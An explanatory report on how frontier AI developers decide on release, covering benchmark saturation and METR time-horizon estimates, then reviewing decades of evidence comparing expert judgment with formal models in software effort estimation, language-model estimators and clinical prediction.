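# Expert judgment and formal risk models in decisions to release frontier AI

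## Release decisions, formal risk models and expert judgment

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI releases a new one to the public, it has to judge whether the possible harm is acceptable. It then makes a release decision, which is whether to deploy, restrict, delay or withhold the model. Developers also make scaling decisions, which are about whether to train a more capable model or use one inside the company.

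A developer can use a formal procedure to make either decision, for example by setting a test score in advance above which it will not release the model. It can also ask experts to weigh the evidence and give a verdict. Psychologists and forecasters have compared these two approaches since the 1950s, mostly on questions unrelated to AI.

### What a developer decides, and on what evidence

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of a harm's severity and its likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard process, in which analysts estimate the risk and compare it with criteria the organisation set beforehand. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and estimate it again. Release is rarely all or nothing. A developer can open access in stages, limit it to approved users, or host the model on its own servers so nobody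 outside holds a copy. It can also withdraw a model after launch. Outsiders know much less about how companies decide on internal use, although the most capable systems often run inside the company first.

The evidence comes in several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Red-teaming is less structured, with testers attacking the system to try to draw out dangerous behaviour. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the AI model. Developers also have the impressions of their own staff, who work with a new model before anyone else.

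According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), capability tests dominate pre-release risk analysis. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such tests measure what an AI model can do, not the risk it poses. Even a perfect test would therefore leave the risk uncertain. If a model can write working malware, for example, the harm depends on how many attackers use it, which other skills they lack and how quickly defenders respond.

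To build a formal risk model, analysts pick a scenario, such as criminals using AI to extort money from small businesses, and split it into steps. They assign numbers to each step, with and without help from AI, and combine them into an estimate of probability or loss. Where no historical record exists, experts may have to supply the numbers. The leading developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which company policy calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller assessment.

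### How tests stop discriminating

AI models typically do very badly on a new benchmark. Scores then climb as developers improve their models, until the best ones get nearly everything right, a stage usually called saturation. David Rein, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes this pattern in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP.

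Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, gave the word a statistical definition. On a saturated benchmark, the top AI models score close to the highest level anyone has observed, and the differences between them are no larger than chance could produce. To measure the bunching, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and compute an index:

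S = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap between the scores becomes small relative to its standard error. For example, the best AI model might score 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best 93%. Akhtar and colleagues treat this test as having only 20 questions, the square root of 400, so that a few very large benchmarks do not distort the comparison. The standard error is then 7.5 percentage points, R is about 0.27 and the index is 0.93. If the two scores were 70% and 50%, the index would be about 0.18.

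Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends on the square-root convention. Counting all 400 questions lowers the index in the first example from 0.93 to 0.24, and when Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks barely changed, so the study is better evidence about which tests are more saturated than about how many are. The index is also high whenever AI models' scores are close together, even if all the models fail the test, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

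A saturated test cannot rank AI models, but the bigger problem for a release decision is that it cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. A low score is some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though testers may have allowed it fewer attempts or weaker tools than users will have. A near-perfect score shows only that the model's ability is at least enough to answer the hardest questions on the test. Developers have tended to justify release by citing upper limits on risk, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by someone at METR, describes how that argument was becoming harder to support by early 2026.

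METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the width of that interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks. A developer with a 40-hour threshold could not have told from this test whether Opus 4.6 exceeded it.

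Harder tests are possible, but they take a lot of time and money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people complete each task to establish its difficulty would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Uplift trials take months, and a newer AI model may be out before they finish. They have also become harder to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task harder to measure.

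METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, AI models designed evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, finding none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such a task can still register improvement well beyond current systems, but its score depends on the researchers' judgment. Anthropic had already relied more heavily on judgment with Opus 4.6, when it surveyed 16 of its researchers about an ability that its tests could no longer rule out.

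### The quantification step

*Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) distinguishes expert judgment from formal models only by the last stage of an estimate, the "quantification step", where an understanding of the problem is turned into a number. An estimate is a judgment if that step is intuitive, and it comes from a formal model if the step is mechanical, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. The same distinction applies to a verdict such as "safe to release", even when people score the tests.

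Expert judgment and formal models can share every step except the last. A team may break a project into forty activities, consult records of past work and fill in a checklist, but it is still using judgment if someone finishes by saying "I think that's about six months". Expert judgment therefore covers anything from a hunch to structured elicitation, which follows a fixed protocol to get estimates from several experts independently and then combine them. When people merge the finished results of a model and an expert, Jørgensen classes the estimate as a combination, and distinguishes mechanical merging, such as a simple average, from merging by judgment.

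Most real procedures combine formal models with expert judgment. Jørgensen gives the example of a programmers' rule of thumb that a "small" module of "high" complexity takes about 30 hours of work. The rule is a formal model because the same inputs always give the same estimate. But someone has to judge the module's size before it exists, and if an optimist wrongly expects it to be small, the estimate will be too low. In an experiment by Kusters, van Genuchten and Heemstra (1990), which Jørgensen reviewed, fourteen project leaders estimated one software project from the same description, first without a model and then with two commercial models. Their estimates varied almost as much from person to person with the models as without them.

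A capability threshold has the same structure. People use their judgment to choose the benchmark, the limit and the number of attempts the AI model gets, and comparing the score with the limit then requires no further judgment.

### Effort estimation

The fullest record of experts and formal models working on the same problem comes from effort estimation, which is predicting how many hours of work a software project or task will take. Clients need the estimate to decide whether a project is worth paying for, and managers need it to plan. Estimates are often wrong, and Jørgensen cites a review in which projects took 30–40% more effort, on average, than estimated. Researchers have built formal models to improve on this since at least the 1960s, and by 2007 Jørgensen and a colleague had counted 184 journal papers on them, but most software professionals kept using their own judgment.

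Experts and models can be compared directly because they predict the same quantity, and its actual value is known once the project ends. Forecasts of AI catastrophe do not allow a similar comparison. A project's outcome can depend partly on the forecast, however, since a team that believes in an estimate may work to meet it. Jørgensen warns that this could make experts look more accurate than they are if people feel more committed to their own estimates than to a model's.

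Many of the models take this form:

Effort = a × Size^b × Adjustment factor

Size can be the expected number of lines of code or a measure of what the software has to do. The constants a and b describe how effort grows with size, and the adjustment factor corrects for things like complexity and the team's skills and tools. Suppose a is 3, b is 1.1, and size is in thousands of lines. A program of 10,000 lines gives 3 × 10^1.1, or about 38 person-months. If the team is using a development method for the first time, the adjustment factor might be 1.2, which raises the estimate to 45. With the same adjustment, a program twice as long would need 97 person-months, somewhat more than double, because b is above 1. If the estimator had guessed 8,000 lines instead of 10,000, the estimate would have been 35, and nothing in the result would have shown that the guess was wrong.

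Much depends on where a and b come from. Most commercial tools assume that size and effort are related in about the same way everywhere, and offer standard corrections for unusual projects. Some other models let a company enter its own past productivity. A fully calibrated model gets its relationships from projects that the company, or one doing similar work, has finished.

Even then, the model uses only a few variables. An expert may have read the client's requirements, sat in the meetings and learned that the programmer on the job solved nearly the same problem last year. Facts that the experts know but the model does not take as input are called contextual information. They make a field comparison realistic, but they also mean that the expert and the model use different evidence.

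Researchers commonly score the estimates by their mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. The error for each project is the difference between the estimated and actual effort, ignoring direction, as a percentage of the actual effort, and the MAPE is the average of these errors. If three projects took 100, 200 and 50 hours and the estimates were 80, 260 and 55, the errors are 20%, 30% and 10%, and the MAPE is 20%. Errors can be far larger, as in the 1990 experiment, where the project took eight person-months and the project leaders' mean estimate was 28.4, an error of 255%.

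A few large overestimates can dominate the average in MAPE, because an estimate that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. MAPE also does not account for the consequences of errors. An estimate 30% too low scores the same as one 30% too high, even where an overrun would ruin the client and an underrun would only leave some programmers idle.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

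The most direct evidence on whether to trust experts or formal models comes from studies that give both the same estimation problem and compare their estimates with the outcome. In software, these studies can show which came closer and under what conditions. Similar comparisons in medicine and business test whether a pattern holds elsewhere, including in fields where the underlying relationships are more stable than in programming. Comparisons of accuracy seldom explain why the experts went wrong. Experiments are better at that because a researcher can change one detail of a project description and see whether the estimates change, although participants usually cannot question a client or a colleague as they would at work. Other studies combine expert and model estimates and check whether the result is more accurate than either one alone.

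Published risk models for frontier AI set out their scenarios and arithmetic, so a reader can trace how much of a result rests on data and how much on expert opinion, but there are hardly any outcomes to test them against. Company policies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describe what is supposed to determine whether a model is released. Records of actual decisions show what developers did, though mostly as reported by the developers themselves. These records are weak evidence of whether developers chose well, because when a company releases a model and no disaster follows, the risk may have been small or the company may have been lucky.

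## Software effort estimation: sixteen comparisons of experts and models

For his 2007 review, Jørgensen looked for every study comparing judgment-based estimates of software effort with estimates from formal models. He went through a list of journal papers that he and a colleague had compiled, searched a database for conference papers, and found seventeen studies. He left one out because it gave too little detail about where its estimates came from. He then sent his summaries of the other sixteen to their authors. He received replies for thirteen studies, which led only to small corrections.

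The experts were more accurate on average in ten of the sixteen studies, and the models in six. According to Jørgensen, most researchers outside software engineering were surprised that the models were not more accurate than the experts, as they usually are in fields such as medicine, while most software engineers were surprised that the experts' advantage was not larger.

### What the ten-to-six score rests on

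Each study counted once, although one had 14 estimates and another had 140. Jørgensen therefore took the twelve studies that reported a MAPE and weighted them by their number of observations, which put the experts' error at 99% and the models' at 107%. Both figures are far above the 30–40% that is typical in companies, because a few laboratory experiments with many estimates gave participants little of the information they would have had at work. Without the experiment with the largest errors, which had five experts and two models, both figures fell to 78%, so the experts' lead on this measure came from that experiment alone.

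Six of the sixteen were field studies of estimates people had made for real projects. They split three to three between experts and models, and none found a large difference. Three of the six were questionnaire surveys. A survey can show whether organisations that use models have larger or smaller overruns than others, but those organisations may also differ in many other ways. A fourth followed seven student teams.

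The remaining two studies examined estimates made inside companies. The models were more accurate in both, but neither result is clear-cut. In the first, from 1997, estimates made with a model missed by 10% on average and the experts' estimates by 20%. But only five of the 26 projects had used the model, and applying the same method exactly as the textbooks prescribe would have given an error of 58%. The company's estimators had probably mixed a good deal of their own judgment into the model's results. In the second, Grimstad and Jørgensen's study of eighteen projects, the errors were 7% for the model and 18% for the experts. But the estimators had used the model only when they had some experience of similar projects, and unfamiliar projects are harder than average to estimate. Among projects where the estimator had some experience, the errors were 7% for the model and 10% for the experts.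 None of the other field studies checked for this problem, so some of them may also have understated the experts' accuracy.

The tally also depends on how the reviewer classifies each study. Jørgensen's 2004 paper, *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, compared fifteen studies and found five in favour of experts, five in favour of models and five with no difference. Twelve of those studies also appear in his 2007 review. In 2004 he classed four of the twelve as wins for experts, four as wins for models and four as ties. In 2007 he classed nine as wins for experts and three as wins for models.

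Most of this change came from the scoring rule. The 2007 comparison had no category for ties, and where a study had tested several models, it used their average accuracy. Atkinson and Shepperd (1994), for example, tested four models on 21 projects. The best model had an error of 8%, the experts had 39%, and the other three models had 50%, 68% and 99%. Jørgensen counted this study as favoring the models in 2004 and the experts in 2007. The later rule fits better when a company can't know which model will be best, and the earlier rule when it can first test several models on its own finished projects. Under either rule, the 8% probably understates the error a company would see in practice, because the models used the actual size of the finished software, which nobody knows when a project starts.

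### Best and worst experts

Some studies also reported how the best and worst estimators did. For each pairing, the table shows the number of studies in which the experts were more accurate and the number in which the models were.

| | Best expert | Average of experts | Worst expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best model** | Experts 2, models 0 | Experts 1, models 7 | Experts 0, models 2 |
| **Average of models** | Experts 2, models 0 | Experts 10, models 6 | Experts 0, models 2 |
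| **Worst model** | Experts 2, models 0 | Experts 6, models 2 | Experts 0, models 2 |

The best model in a study was usually more accurate than the average expert, and the worst model was usually less accurate. Only two studies reported on individual experts. In both, every model was less accurate than the best expert and more accurate than the worst. One of the two is weak evidence about individuals because each of its 68 software professionals estimated only one project, so the "best expert" may have made a lucky guess.

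The other is the experiment that Jørgensen removed from the weighted average. In *Software-Effort Estimation*, Vicinanza, Mukhopadhyay and Prietula (1991) recruited five project managers from different companies, each with at least ten years' experience and a reputation for accurate estimates. The managers received data on ten finished projects, one at a time, and thought aloud as they estimated the effort for each. The projects had taken between 23 and 1,107 worker-months. The data gave values for 37 factors that the models also used, including the actual number of lines of code, but included no written description of what the software had to do.

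The researchers compared the managers with two formal models. Function Points measures a program's size by counting things it has to handle, such as external files, and weighting them. COCOMO is a formula of the kind described earlier, with size measured in lines of code. Neither had been fitted to the companies in question. The errors (MAPE) were as follows:

| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Manager 2 | 32% |
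| Manager 5 | 66% |
| Function Points | 107% |
| Manager 4 | 141% |
| Manager 3 | 146% |
| COCOMO | 758% |
| Manager 1 | 1,107% |

The managers' average error was 298% and the models' was 433%, so this counts as one of the ten wins for experts. But three of the five managers were less accurate than Function Points. Without Manager 1, the managers' average error falls to 96%.

Manager 1 had worked on military software and was the only one of the five with no experience of projects like these. Manager 2, the most accurate, had the most relevant experience and tried to recall a similar project he or she had managed as a starting point. The other four started from a typical productivity rate and adjusted it for the project's features.

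The same researchers later gave Manager 2 five more projects, and the error was 31%. That makes luck a less likely explanation for the first result, although five projects are not many. They also built a program, Estor, to imitate the manager's method. It finds a similar past project and applies rules to adjust for the differences (Vicinanza, Prietula and Mukhopadhyay, 1990, *Case-Based Reasoning in Software Effort Estimation*). One rule raises the estimate by 20% if the old project had a small staff and the new one has a large staff. Estor's error on the five new projects was 53%, about half that of Function Points. Jørgensen counts this follow-up as a separate win for experts, even though its only expert was the best of the original five.

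Companies have to choose an estimator before they know how accurate the estimate will be. Reputation was not enough to identify the best one in this experiment, since all five managers had a good reputation. Past accuracy helps somewhat. Jørgensen cites a study of twenty software professionals with similar backgrounds in which the correlation between accuracy on earlier and later tasks was 0.40. Someone using the earlier errors to guess which of two people would be more overoptimistic next time would have been right 68% of the time. Experience with very similar projects is another useful sign. Choosing a model may be no easier, as MacDonell and Shepperd (2003) could not find a rule that identified the most accurate method for a given task.

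### Calibration to the organisation

Jørgensen graded a model's calibration as low if it assumed the same relationships everywhere, medium if it used the organisation's own productivity figures, and high if it was built entirely from the organisation's own or similar projects. According to the study descriptions in the review's appendix, models with low calibration did worse than the average expert in four of six studies and better in one, with one mixed. Highly calibrated models did worse in two of eight studies and better in three, with three mixed. Jørgensen calls this a weak connection. The one model with low calibration that did better may not be a real exception, because its developers had built it from projects much like the ones it estimated.

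A study by Niessink and van Vliet (1997) is more informative than these counts because it tested two levels of calibration on the same 140 maintenance tasks in one company. A model that searched the company's own records for similar tasks had an error of 40%, compared with 57% for the experts and 71% for a Function Points model with medium calibration. The comparison favoured the first model because it could draw on tasks completed after the one it was estimating, and because the software had tried several versions of the model and reported only the best.

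The enormous error of COCOMO in the experiment with five managers shows what a lack of calibration can do. Vicinanza and colleagues fitted a straight line relating COCOMO's estimates for the ten projects to the actual effort in worker-months:

Actual effort = 0.16 × Estimate − 14

If COCOMO estimated 1,000 worker-months, for example, the line predicts an actual effort of 146. This line accounted for 70% of the variation in actual effort, against about 60% for the equivalent line for Function Points, even though COCOMO's average error was seven times as large. COCOMO was fairly good at telling larger projects from smaller ones, but its estimates were several times too high. A company with records of its own past projects could have corrected much of that error by scaling the estimates down. The corrected estimates would have been a little less accurate than the line suggests, because the researchers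 fitted the line to the same ten projects it describes.

Jørgensen's 2004 review found a clearer pattern in the laboratory experiments. Experts were more accurate in all four experiments with uncalibrated models, but calibrated models did at least as well as experts in the other four. The experts also differed between the two groups, however. Three of the experiments with calibrated models used students, and the fourth gave professionals the project data in an unfamiliar format. The eight experiments therefore don't show whether calibration improved the models or the experts were worse.

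### Information that only the experts have

Experts do better when they have contextual information, which is the second condition in the 2007 review. In four studies the experts received only the information the models received, and their average error was 157%. It was 36% in the studies where the experts knew more than the models and the MAPE was available. Jørgensen takes this as a sign that contextual information considerably improves expert estimates, but warns that the two groups of studies may not be fully comparable.

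The extra information may not account for most of the difference. The 157% is an average of four studies, with errors of 298%, 31%, 56% and 243%. Leaving out only Manager 1 reduces it to about 106%. The models' errors also differed between the two groups. A similar average of the figures in the appendix gives a model error of more than 200% where the experts had no extra information and about 30% where they did. Even without COCOMO, the first figure is about 100%. The models never received the contextual information, so it cannot have made them more accurate. The projects in the four experiments were probably harder to estimate for other reasons.

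The experts did not win more often when they had more information than the models. They were more accurate than the models in three of the four studies where both had the same information, and in seven of the twelve where the experts knew more. A project leader who knows the programmers and has talked to the client could still plausibly use that knowledge. In a 2004 review, Jørgensen rated the evidence for this as strong, but drew mainly on business forecasting. The sixteen software studies add little to that evidence, and none was designed to test when experts or models do better. An experiment to test this could give half of its experts the model's inputs and the other half the full project file.

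The studies describe the models in detail but give little detail about how the experts worked. They usually group quick guesses with estimates based on checklists and historical records as one method, expert judgment. Only one study allowed models to be compared with groups of experts, although companies often use groups to estimate large projects. A company that already uses a careful procedure for expert estimates might therefore do better than these averages suggest.

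### Very large projects

Jørgensen's third suggestion is that models are most useful where people are likely to be strongly overoptimistic. He mentions very large projects in particular in the abstract of another version of the review, *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (2007). The evidence comes from two studies, and he considers it weak. In one, the field study in which only five projects used the model, all errors above 30% came from expert estimates.

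The other is a survey of 597 Dutch companies by Heemstra and Kusters (1991). Among very large projects, 48% of those in companies without models kept their overrun below 10%, compared with 33% in companies with models. But 9.5% of the very large projects in companies without models took more than twice the estimated effort, while none of the 21 in companies with models did. With so few projects, that difference could be chance. If the true rate had been 9.5% in both groups, 21 projects would have produced no such overruns about one time in eight.

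In 2004, however, Jørgensen had concluded that models tend to do worse on a project much larger than any in the data behind them, because the formula has to extrapolate beyond the data it was fitted to. Both suggestions could be right, since a model may be off by more on a typical large project and still be less prone to extreme optimism. Which matters more depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. Average accuracy is a poor guide for a company that can absorb many small overruns but not one huge one, and for an AI developer worried mainly about rare disasters.

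### The debate between Jørgensen and Boehm

In 2009 *IEEE Software* asked Jørgensen and Barry Boehm, who led the development of COCOMO, to argue opposite sides, although both favoured combining expert judgment with formal models. In Jørgensen and Boehm's *Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen argues that companies and researchers should put their effort into improving expert judgment. He writes that after more than forty years and over a thousand studies and reports, few people used formal models, and the models had not proved more accurate. Only 15% of journal papers on effort estimation had analysed judgment, he adds, so there was probably more to gain from improving it.

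Boehm replied that ten wins out of sixteen was not conclusive, especially because many of the studies used data from finished projects, when more is known than at the start. He also noted that the industry mostly relied on expert estimates and was doing badly with them. In one set of surveys, only about 30% of projects delivered their software within their estimates, and in an analysis of 50 completed projects, only four had estimates within 10% of the outcome. Jørgensen agreed that expert estimates were poor but was surprised that models had not done better. Boehm's figures do not show whether models are more accurate, because they include no comparison with companies that relied on models.

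Their main technical disagreement was about whether software projects are regular enough for a formula to predict effort. Jørgensen cited an analysis in which the relationship between project size and effort varied greatly across twelve data sets. That relationship can also shift within one company as people learn or the technology changes. A formula fitted to last year's projects may then be wrong about this year's, and a more complicated formula can be even less accurate because it fits accidents in the old data.

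Boehm accepted that size alone predicts effort badly, and said this was why modern models include other factors. The basic version of COCOMO, which uses little more than size, came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort for 29% of the 63 projects in its database. With 15 further factors the share rose to 78%. The extra factors therefore explain much of the variation, but a model should do well on its own database, so the test is weaker evidence of how it would do on new projects. Boehm added that some studies had tested only the basic version, or had counted lines of code and working hours differently from the model's definitions. In one evaluation he and his colleagues had found that such mismatched definitions caused differences of a factor of three. A model can also estimate accurately how much effort an extra feature would add even if its estimate of the total is wrong.

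Jørgensen also objected that some important facts are too specific for any general formula, such as a serious conflict between a project leader and his best programmer. Boehm answered that COCOMO already includes a rating for how well a team communicates and cooperates. But someone has to choose that rating, and if it has a large effect on the result, the model depends on the same kind of judgment it was supposed to replace. Jørgensen had often seen projects that officially used a model but in practice used it to disguise an expert's estimate.

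Boehm's best argument for models is that a client or manager can talk an expert into reducing an estimate, but can't lower a formula's result without changing its inputs. Somebody has to go on record as reducing the project's expected size or raising the team's rating, and others can then challenge the change. Jørgensen responded that models are not objective, because pressure can affect the judgments that go into them. That is true, but with a model it is easier to see afterwards which input changed. This advantage disappears if the inputs are so vague that nobody can say whether a rating is wrong. Whether inputs can be checked also matters when an AI developer under commercial pressure has to judge whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

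Boehm argued that models also make sensitivity analysis easier. Early in a project, estimates can be off by a factor of two to four because nobody yet knows enough about the requirements or the solution. A company may want to know what happens if the software turns out 50% larger or it has to hire less experienced staff. A formula can quickly work through hundreds of such cases, which experts do not have time to do. Jørgensen had seen no evidence that this helped in practice. He argued that a model may need to represent the underlying relationships even better to show reliably how one factor affects effort than to produce a single estimate.

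Boehm and his colleagues offered a survey as evidence that people in the field found models useful for some purposes. It asked 16 managers who buy software and 28 cost specialists to compare models with human judgment on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant about equal value and higher scores favoured models. The managers and specialists gave average scores of 4.3 and 4.4 for preparing cost proposals, and 3.6 and 3.8 for analysing risk or sensitivity. They favoured judgment for deciding whether to build software in-house or buy it, with scores of 2.35 and 2.7. The respondents were attending events on cost estimation, so they may have been unusually fond of models, and the survey measured opinions rather than accuracy. Still, the results suggest that a company might sensibly use a model for some decisions and judgment for others.

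In his closing statement, Boehm said that many companies that regularly overrun throw away their old estimates and so can't learn from them. The most successful organisations he had seen used both models and experts, kept the estimates, and compared them with the results to correct whichever had been wrong. He no longer believed this would lead to near-perfect estimates, because software changes too fast. He recommended planning projects so that teams can drop less important features when an estimate proves wrong. Jørgensen readily agreed, but thought this left open whether a company should spend its limited time on better models or better judgment.

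### Machine-learning and language-model estimators

The formal models in these reviews were mostly simple formulas or searches for similar past projects. Since then, researchers have tried machine learning and, more recently, large language models, which can read a task description directly. The newer estimators are easier to use, but there is still little evidence that they beat experts who know the project.

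Much of the newer research predicts story points, which are scores that programming teams give to small tasks to express their relative effort. In 2019 researchers reported that Deep-SE, a neural network trained on the text of such tasks, beat all the simpler methods they had tried. Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022), in *Agile Effort Estimation*, repeated the test with more projects. They compared Deep-SE with a method that ignores the text and always predicts the median score, and Deep-SE was significantly better in only 8 of 42 cases. They also fixed a bug in the code for a later system, GPT2SP, and found that the corrected version was significantly better than the median on only 3 of 16 projects. These results support Jørgensen's warning in the debate that more advanced models often add little.

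Language models do better, even without training on a company's own tasks. *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on tasks from 16 projects. The average correlation between a model's predictions and the team's scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.38. The best conventional system, trained on 80% of each project's data, reached 0.33. Calibrating the best language model with five examples from the same project, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, raised its correlation from 0.38 to 0.45. But the scores were the developers' own estimates, so even a perfect match would show only that the model agreed with the developers, who may have been wrong about how long the work would take.

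In November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of time estimates by developers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 software tasks for which the developers had later recorded their actual hours. The rank correlation between estimated and actual times, which would be 1 if the estimates put all the tasks in the right order, was 0.50 for the developers and 0.44 for Claude. The correlation between the logarithms of the times was 0.67 for the developers and 0.46 for Claude. The developers knew the code and how long similar tasks had taken, while Claude had only a title and a description. Adding ten examples with their actual times raised Claude's logarithmic correlation slightly, to 0.48, but lowered its rank correlation to 0.39. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

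This is the closest recent equivalent of the studies in Jørgensen's review, and its result is similar, with a modest lead for experts who had contextual information. It doesn't show how much of the lead came from that information, because nobody tested the developers without it. Newer AI models may have closed the gap, since Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessor and AI companies have released much stronger models since.

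METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI. Across only 34 cases, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with those of METR's staff, on the logarithmic scale, and were usually within a factor of two or three of them. METR notes that this correlation is higher than the developers' 0.67 in Anthropic's data. However, the developers' estimates were compared with recorded times, which is a stronger test than comparison with other people's estimates.

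In most of these cases the language model's estimates were longer than the staff's. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found a similar bias when leading AI models predicted how long they themselves would take to answer a request. Their median estimates were four to six times too long, although GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual times. As with COCOMO, much of the error was in the scale. In *AgentTime* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled human would take about four times as long as it would on the same tasks, so newer models do take some account of who is doing the work. The newer models' forecasts of their own time were more accurate for longer tasks.

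A formula can still estimate how long a task takes people more accurately than a language model can. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a statistical method that doesn't use the task's content. It scores each task's difficulty by which AI models succeed at it, then converts the score into human working time using a relationship fitted to METR's tasks, which have known human times. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, 92.3% of the method's estimates were between half and double the actual human time, while language models' estimates were consistently too long. The study supports calibration, but it included no human experts, so it doesn't show whether the method would have been more accurate than they were.

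Language models might also help with Jørgensen's complaint that people do not want to use formal models. Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, built AI agents that discuss an estimate with developers until they reach agreement. The developers who tried them were overwhelmingly positive, though this does not show that the agents made their estimates more accurate.

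It is unclear whether a language model's estimate should count as a formal model or as something closer to judgment. Shetty and colleagues used a setting that reduces randomness, so the same text should usually give the same answer, but small changes in wording can change it. When Anthropic rephrased its question, the correlation between Claude's new and old estimates was between 0.89 and 0.93. That is high, but a formula would give identical estimates for the same task. People also can't trace Claude's estimate to a particular assumption, as they could with the size or the team rating in COCOMO. A company that replaced its expert with a language model might get cheaper and more consistent estimates, but it would lose the record of changed inputs that Boehm saw as a defence against pressure.

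## Comparisons in medicine and business, and when expertise can be trusted

Experts won ten of the sixteen comparisons in software, which is unusual. In most other fields where researchers have made the comparison, simple statistical rules have done as well as experts or better, often with less information.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies. Each study compared the predictions of experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of a simple formula, for outcomes such as academic success or violence. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), point out that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. By 1986 Meehl knew of nearly ninety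 studies, on subjects from football results to liver disease. In a passage that Jørgensen quotes, he wrote that hardly half a dozen showed even a weak tendency in favour of the clinician.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formal methods were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. They were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. In a later preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies favouring the clinicians at no more than 5%. In roughly half of the studies, then, neither method had a clear advantage. Ties were also common in Jørgensen's 2004 review of software studies when he allowed for them, but the software experts beat the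 models about as often as they lost to them, whereas clinicians almost never beat the formal methods.

Much of the older evidence is weak, at least on crime. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of earlier reviews, found that 89% of the underlying studies had serious flaws in their methods. Many used court or administrative decisions as a stand-in for experts' predictions. The researchers therefore began a new analysis limited to direct comparisons.

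*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of how likely someone was to offend, using methods the researchers registered in advance. Scores from risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. This held after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias in the studies, and across different populations and settings.

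The advantage of formal tools over unaided judgment may come partly from their structure rather than their arithmetic. Some tools add up points by a fixed formula. Others give the assessor a fixed list of factors but leave the final rating to judgment, an approach called structured professional judgment. According to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal*, one meta-analysis found no significant difference in accuracy between the two kinds. Tools that outperform unaided judgment can still be wrong about most of the people they classify as high risk. In the same meta-analysis, only 41% of the people whom tools for violent offending classed as high risk later committed a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not.

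A 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues found that predictions in hiring and university admissions were consistently worse when people combined test scores and other data in their heads than when they used a formula. This was true even of experts who knew the jobs and organisations in question. For job performance, combining the same kind of data by formula improved prediction by more than 50%.

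In medical diagnosis, a rule that classifies more patients as ill will miss fewer cases of disease but raise more false alarms. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that the differences between rules and doctors' judgment probably came from their different thresholds for diagnosing disease, so the better choice for a given disease depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

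### Why rules do well

In a 1989 review of the evidence, summarised by Jørgensen, Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave two main reasons for the success of statistical rules. The first is that formulas avoid the inconsistency often found in expert judgment. The second is that a formula fitted to past cases weights each piece of evidence by how well it predicts the outcome. Experts have trouble telling useful from useless evidence, partly because they get poor or misleading feedback on their judgments.

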